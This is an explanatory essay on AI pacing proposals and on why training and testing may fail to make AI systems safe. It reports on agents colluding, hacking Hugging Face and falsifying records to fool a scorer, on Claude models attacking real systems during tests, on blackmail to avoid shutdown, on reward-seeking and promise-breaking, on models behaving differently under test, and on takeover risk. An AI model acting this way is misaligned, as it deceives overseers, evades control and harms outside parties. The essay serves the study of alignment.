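Trump said in November that guardrails were acceptable if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Companies reason the same way about one another. A government that could free companies from their race may therefore refuse because it is in a race with another country.

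### Proposals to limit capability

Late in November, OpenAI suggested limits that each company could adopt separately. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing them partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model's perplexity is 2 if it always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half, and 4 if it always gives it one quarter. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. Companies track loss during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

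On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked for agreement on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, companies would commit not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. They would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

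How long such a limit would last depends on how fast loss is falling. Using figures for 13 OpenAI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company would take more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss at the old rate, but about four months at the new one.

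Pretraining loss has serious weaknesses as a measure, as Kaplan (2026) argued in Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks such as writing code. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to put more effort into that stage, and their models could become much more capable without crossing the limit.

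Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how companies could game a limit on perplexity. A company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which does contain Z, so its perplexity would be high and it would seem less capable than it was. They still think a limit would be useful as part of a larger system.

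This exchange is some evidence that rivals can cooperate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who accepted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought that shared safety measures mattered more. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. Both companies gave away information they would normally keep secret, although neither slowed down by doing so.

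### When companies did stop

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, which disproves the crudest form of the competition argument, that competition prevents any company from pausing. In August, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

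*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. These precautions take time and money, and OpenAI adopted them while its competitors kept working.

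OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen behind because of its pause. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Perhaps companies overestimate how far a short pause would set them back. But OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong and regulators were already asking questions. Competition might still keep a company from pausing over a danger it only suspects.

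Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of that. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

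Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, instead described a delay in training, which matches Amodei's own words.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, besides delaying the model, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they might have been reacting to something else.

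Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, which is one of the better arguments for having them.

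### How much time the pauses buy

Six weeks is a long time relative to the gap between the leading American companies, which Amodei wrote are rarely more than a few months apart. But delaying one training run by six weeks delays other work by less, because the researchers and the AI systems that help them keep working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought the real figure was slightly higher.

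Anthropic also promised a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects:

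| | 14-day wait | 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks later | about 2 months later |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later with a 60-day wait |

The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent. They also assume that the waiting period applies throughout a stretch of very fast progress. Even so, they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain.

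In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Häggström writes that Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

All these pauses were shorter than the few months that can separate leading companies. That fits a milder form of the competition argument, in which a company can be as careful as its lead allows. It also fits the simpler explanation that the companies needed a few weeks to fix particular problems. A pause long enough for a competitor to overtake the company would be much stronger evidence against the argument.

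In an older case, Anthropic held back for longer. It had a first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and other public systems had narrowed. Competition clearly affected the timing, but there was also a respectable reason, since a release adds less danger when people can already use something similar.

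Companies also hold models back today. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the race much if the company uses the model to build the next one. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

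AI companies don't seem to have slowed their releases. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic and Meta also released new models in October or November. Companies had probably trained many of these models before the September appeal, so any slowdown might not show up until 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework in January on the pace of development.

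### Do calls for pacing protect the leaders?

Companies that are already ahead might want everyone to slow down because newcomers would have less chance of overtaking them. A rich company can also more easily afford rules that require audits and evaluators. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's call in June wasn't genuine and that Amodei probably wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

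This criticism has some merit. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is roughly what a critic would expect the leader of a successful company to want. But any solution to a collective action problem has to meet the same condition, because companies won't agree to something that ruins them.

Whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on how it works. If the government fixed each company's rate of progress, the ranking would stay much as it is. A ceiling on capability would let other companies catch up while the leader waited. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also mainly slow the leaders. Amodei's legislative proposals keep companies liable for the harm they cause and leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, which would be unusual requests from someone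 seeking light regulation.

People can also have mixed motives. A pacing rule might both protect Anthropic's profits and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, just as a ban on unsafe aircraft benefits established manufacturers as well as passengers. Critics are right to look at who gains from the details of such a rule, but a company's self-interest doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

### Are the careful companies careful enough?

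Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the aims its developers want. Developers train these systems without understanding how they work inside, and a superintelligence built this way would probably pursue aims incompatible with human survival. On this view, even the most cautious frontier company is reckless, whatever safety measures it adopts, because it is trying to build something it doesn't know how to control.

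Yudkowsky and Soares agree that catastrophe is likely but reject the idea that responsible developers would cause it. The disagreement is partly about whether good intentions and hard work are enough to make a developer responsible, and partly about facts. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate.

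Anthropic has also lost support among people who share its concerns. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was less harsh but attributed the low current risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities.

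Much of this dispute is about whether a careful company makes a good outcome more likely by joining the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough numbers. The commenter assumed an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its presence raises the overall chance of success from 60% to about 67%, and stopping alone would give up that gain.

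That calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't change how the other companies behave. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing, Anthropic encourages them to race too. If the extra pressure lowers everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the total falls to about 57%, which is worse than if Anthropic had stayed out. But Anthropic's example may also make other companies more careful. Amodei says he has told new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it.

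Anthropic's plan may also depend on having a lead over other developers that it can use up on safety work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, a company could race for years to gain time for safety work and get only a few weeks.

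## Why careful training can still produce unsafe behaviour

A lead over competitors gives a company time for safety work, but it also has to know what work to do. Nobody has a reliable way to give an AI system exactly the aims its developer wants. A careful developer with plenty of time could still train a system that behaves well for months and then does something nobody intended.

### How a good intention can lead to a bad aim

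Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, through training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task many times and an automatic grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another AI model that rates its answers. Training then makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

Nobody can directly measure how honest and useful an AI is, so developers grade it on something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such targets often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, a tutoring company that wants its pupils to understand algebra may reward its AI tutor for the number of exercises they finish, because practice usually helps. The tutor can then score well by setting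 very easy exercises.

A better target wouldn't determine what the model learns, because the grader scores actions and several motives can lead to the same actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. A program for finding pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture.

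Models can also find mistakes in how they are graded during training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a deliberate loophole. The language models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

### Three agents with the same score

A hypothetical company trains an AI agent to check its employees' expense claims. The agent approves or rejects each claim and earns a point when its decision matches an auditor's. The company trains it carefully, using 1,000 real claims and paying two experienced auditors to review every one.

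At least three different agents could get a perfect score:

- An honest agent rejects claims that break the company's rules.
- A habit-following agent rejects taxi rides after midnight, because those happened to be the only invalid claims among the 1,000.
- A score-seeking agent rejects whatever it expects the auditors to reject.

The company then has the agent process 10,000 claims a month, of which 300 are invalid. Only 100 of the invalid claims are for late taxi rides. To save money, the auditors now check only claims above $50, which include 180 of the invalid ones. The agent finds out about this limit.

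| Agent | Score in training | Invalid claims it rejects each month |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 out of 1,000 | 300 |
| Habit-following | 1,000 out of 1,000 | 100 |
| Score-seeking | 1,000 out of 1,000 | 180 |

The company could have caught the habit-following agent by training on more varied claims, because the agent would have lost points on invalid hotel bills. This wouldn't have caught the score-seeking agent, which always has a reason to get training claims right because every one is scored.

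Mistakes by the auditors make the problem worse. If they were wrong about 20 of the 1,000 claims, the honest agent would score 980. A score-seeking agent that could predict the auditors' mistakes would score 1,000, so training would favour it over the honest one.

Researchers call this kind of motive *reward-seeking*. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want a high score for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by giving its developer no reason to retrain it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

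Training doesn't necessarily produce any of these motives. It makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but a model can behave this way without ever considering its score, let alone pursuing it. For example, a model can write good code because it has learned how to. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how often reward-seeking arises.

### Why more varied training may not help

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

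Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 rounds of training in which a strategy earns reward make it twice as common relative to strategies that earn none. At the start, any particular narrow habit is 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If the model trains for 1,200 rounds on one kind of task and both strategies earn reward throughout, both double 12 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common.

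If the same 1,200 rounds are split evenly across 12 kinds of task, each habit is rewarded in only 100 rounds and doubles once. Reward-seeking is rewarded in every round, so it doubles 12 times and becomes 4,096 times as common as it was at the start. It ends up about twice as common as any single habit.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

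But honest effort works on every kind of task, so varied tasks should also favour honesty over narrow habits. Which of the two general strategies the model learns may depend on how often the grader makes mistakes and on what the model was like before training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores the second possibility, with "rich-get-richer" dynamics in which an early advantage tends to grow.

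Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the starting point matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a *model spec*, a developer's description of how its AI should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. This gives developers another way to influence a model, but it also means they can't tell what alignment training will teach just by looking at the examples.

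### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers. When those preferences conflict with what users want, a model that seeks a high score should follow the grader, while the new beliefs should have little effect on a model that aims to please users.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted the quotation marks. They chose matters of style like this one because neither answer is better.

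The documents needed to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. When early trials described only one authority's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader could have been trying to please users.

The researchers repeated the procedure at four points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, which suggests that the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

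Højmark and colleagues then tried something more serious than quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. This is how often it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
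| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference from the grader. The late model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the leadership wanted honesty and the grader didn't. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early model. Someone who tested only that second condition would have concluded that training had improved the model's character.

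Two other models provided a check on the method. Redwood Research had trained them on programming tasks in a way that led them to cheat on the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in that of Kimi K2.5. This fits the Redwood researchers' earlier impression that the OpenAI model had learned to seek reward more strongly.

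This is probably the best direct evidence so far that ordinary capability training can create the motive, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the results don't show how the public version would behave.

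### What alignment training has managed to fix

Anthropic has tried to train bad behaviour out of its models, with mixed results. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this in older Claude models.

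The obvious method, training on cases that resembled the test, improved the models' scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. The model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

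Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, but adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses cut it to 3%. It also reports that about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of advice on dilemmas did as much good as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test.

These results suggest that a model can learn something broader than "don't blackmail people in this kind of story". But the advice may instead have made the model better at recognising when a story was a test of its ethics. Separate audits make that less likely but don't rule it out.

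Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, partly because it needed to investigate misbehaviour that was already happening.

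Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over well in particular experiments, while Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out. Lindsey's judgement is harder to check than an experiment, but Lindsey sees the failures as well as the successes.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the clearest case so far of many AI agents doing something serious that their developer hadn't intended. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It concentrates on July 7 to 13 and is by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

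To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. It told each agent to use one particular flaw and said that getting the answer another way would count as failure. But the test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be broken in the intended way.

OpenAI had already had a warning. By late June, some agents had gained control of an internal system and were using it to leave one another messages. After their activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI investigated, paused several evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the experiments on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate.

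About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answer for any task. But they thought the scoring system would read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they began large joint projects to fool it.

Some agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11 to look for clues about the scoring system. Roughly 700 agents took part over the whole period. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main attack quickly joined it. They had reached private databases by early July 12, when a large group of them stopped running, probably because something outside their control had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

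The agents were wrong about the scoring system. OpenAI wasn't checking the records of their work, so they could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers". This partly fits reward-seeking, since the whole effort was aimed at getting a passing score.

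Pursuing points for themselves doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. One of them reasoned that it should "obey collective". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this behaviour. If so, a useful habit carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it. The investigation didn't cover how training had led to the behaviour, so this explanation remains a guess.

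Several features of the incident limit how far it generalises. Around 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, but OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents had also been assigned to break into software, so attacking another system was a smaller step for them than for an agent booking flights. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board.

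OpenAI set the scope of the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators wrote that it hadn't removed anything else important to their conclusions. One reader, commenting on a copy on the forum LessWrong, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted OpenAI to give outsiders the sort of access that American air crash investigators get. Another reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part after judging the attack malicious, so that people could honour it.

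### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its developers had intended the models to practise in a simulation, and the models had been told they were in one, but the tests had been set up wrongly and left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

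The people who set up the tests were partly to blame, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. Being told that a real company is imaginary is a fairly good excuse for attacking it, but the models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, given it too little weight and carried on recklessly with their tasks.

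Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to conceal anything in these four cases, whereas the OpenAI agents had put a lot of work into falsifying their records. The Claude models' failure looks more like a narrow focus on finishing the job than a plan to deceive anyone. Either kind of failure can do damage if the job involves hacking.

British government testers reported a separate incident involving Anthropic, whose *Alignment* page also lists an October report on other unintended actions during evaluations and inside the company.

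### How hard is the alignment problem?

Researchers disagree about what this means for much more capable systems. Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike disagree even though both work at Anthropic and co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly about whether methods that help with current models can lead to methods that work for models far smarter than people.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger wrote that current models were mostly quite well aligned but that the hardest parts of alignment were still to come. These include overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and making sure that good behaviour carries over to situations where people can't check it. Leike was more hopeful in a January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*.

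While at OpenAI, Leike worked on a way around the problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan to train an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then have it work out how to align superintelligence. People would have to align only the first system themselves. OpenAI had promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, with a deadline of mid-2027.

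*Returning to ARC* explains why someone might doubt that ordinary methods will last. Even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems, or about training them in ways that don't encourage a takeover, typically expect those methods to fail once people with only untrustworthy advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but many methods could fail at about the same time, so combining them might add less safety than it seems to.

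The hopeful view better explains Kutasov and colleagues' results. If alignment were hopeless with present methods, it would be surprising for a modest amount of ethical advice to nearly eliminate blackmail in stories the model hadn't trained on. Li and colleagues' work on model specs also suggests that developers can influence which values a model learns. Findings like these come from ordinary research, in which people notice a problem, try several fixes and keep the one that works.

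The pessimistic view more easily explains the broken promises and the Hugging Face attack. The late version of o3 was more honest than the early one when it thought honesty would score well and much less honest when it thought it wouldn't, as one would expect if training had taught it to do what the grader rewards. OpenAI had considered GPT-5.6 Sol fit for public use, yet copies of it joined an attack that the agents recognised as wrong. A supporter of the hopeful view can reply that research is supposed to find and fix such faults. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the next model's faults will also be visible and cause only limited harm.

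These findings don't show what will happen once people can no longer check an AI's work. The investigation at OpenAI was a small preview. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model produced well over a thousand pages, some with errors that the investigators missed for a while, and it often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, especially as copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They also thought they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without it.

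## Why tests may not reveal that a system is unsafe

Even when a developer can't tell what a model is aiming for, it can watch what the model does. Developers run *evaluations*, tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and a responsible developer delays a release if the results are worrying. Similar testing works well for car makers. They crash some cars and drive others on quiet roads, and a fault they miss typically causes a few accidents and then a recall.

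Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on the blog Cold Takes, gives four reasons why tests might not reveal that a system is unsafe. A system might hide its bad behaviour, or behave well only while people control it. The systems available for study might be too weak to show the behaviour that matters most, and nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people. Tests can also easily miss rare bad behaviour, even in a system that hides nothing.

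### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails may get through 10,000 tests by luck. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Statisticians often look for the failure rate at which such a lucky result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

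If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number *n* of clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Average failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300,000 |
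| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 |

The real number may be much lower than the bound, and most failures do little harm. It hardly matters if a chatbot gets a café's opening hours wrong 300,000 times. But to show with the same confidence that a disastrous failure happens less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about 3 billion tests without such a failure.

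Even this is too optimistic, because the calculation makes assumptions that AI tests rarely satisfy:

- The tests are independent. If a developer wrote its 10,000 tests by rewording 100 scenarios, and the model treats every version of a scenario alike, it has really run only 100 tests. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.
- The graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.
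- The developer tests only one version. Suppose it keeps changing the model and running 10,000 fresh tests, but none of the changes helps. If the failure rate stays at 3 in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass every test.
- The tests are a random sample of real use. Real users include criminals who search for whatever makes a model fail, and who can use it again and again once they find it.

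Skilled testers try to trick the model and concentrate on situations where a failure would be serious, so a clean result from them is more reassuring than one from 10,000 randomly sampled ordinary requests. But it doesn't put a reliable upper bound on how often the model will fail in use, since nobody knows how the testers' search compares with everything users will do.

### When real use differs from the tests

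A hypothetical company tests an invoice-paying AI agent on 10,000 genuine invoices, and the agent handles them all correctly. Customers then connect the agent to their email, where fraudsters have hidden text in 1% of invoices to mislead it. If the text fools the agent 5% of the time, the agent gets 5 in every 10,000 invoices wrong, which is more than the upper bound from the tests. Testing it on another million genuine invoices wouldn't have revealed the problem.

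Safeguards can also work less well in use than a developer believes, because even thorough testing may not show whether they are working everywhere they should. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's assessment, mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also concluded that one category of chemical and biological risk had been worse than it had thought.

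The most worrying difference between testing and real use is how much power a system has. Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem", after Shakespeare's king, who gives his kingdom to two daughters. They flatter him while he is deciding and treat him with contempt once they have power. During testing, people can retrain a model or shut it down. Later, huge numbers of copies might run companies and infrastructure and be able to stop people from retraining them or shutting them down.

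Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over. Developers can simulate such a chance, but the result is informative only if the model can't tell the simulation from reality or would behave the same way in both.

### When a model recognises a test

In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this by testing cars on the road and understanding the device that detected the tests. Both methods are harder to use on an AI model that might seize power, because giving it a real chance to do so would be too dangerous and nobody fully understands how the model works.

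Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour where graders can see it. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 was much more honest when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty.

Test results can be distorted even if a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, a developer would expect one failure instead of ten, and there is a 37% chance that it would see none. If the model recognised every test, running more of them would not reveal the misbehaviour.

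In a review published in March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of a catastrophe made much more likely by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

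A model that recognises an obviously artificial test may treat it as a game, without meaning to deceive anyone. It is also dangerous for a model to assume too readily that it is being tested, because it may then behave recklessly when its actions have real effects, as the Claude models did when they broke into real companies' systems.

It is hard to know how often models recognise tests. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it might be in one, but this count is only a minimum, since a model may notice without writing it down. Reading a model's written reasoning is still one of the better ways to find out what it is doing, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

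### Why results from weaker systems may not carry over

A developer can only test systems that exist. Karnofsky compares this to studying human medicine using only mice. In 2022, AI models were too limited to deceive their supervisors in the ways that worried Karnofsky, so researchers could hardly test methods for preventing such deception.

This problem has shrunk since then, because researchers can now study deception that arose by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified records of their work to fool a scoring system. Karnofsky expected such cases to appear eventually, but worried that by then companies would be copying such systems as fast as they could and using them to build better ones.

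The gap between today's models and models far more capable than people remains a problem. The more capable models might coordinate so well that nobody could rely on one AI to supervise another, or understand people well enough to talk them into almost anything. Methods that had worked until then could fail without anyone noticing, because a system that was no longer honest might still look honest.

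Karnofsky quotes an analogy for this from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some just want to please the child, and some want to steal the money. The child can interview them and give them trial tasks, but the dishonest applicants know much better than the child what a good answer looks like.

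The analogy assumes that some applicants are dishonest, but whether the same is true of AI systems is in dispute. Hubinger worries about future systems but would probably trust the values of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, over those of an average person. If current models behave well because they have values that will carry over to stronger models, tests of current models are quite informative. But a developer would see much the same test results even if those values would not carry over.

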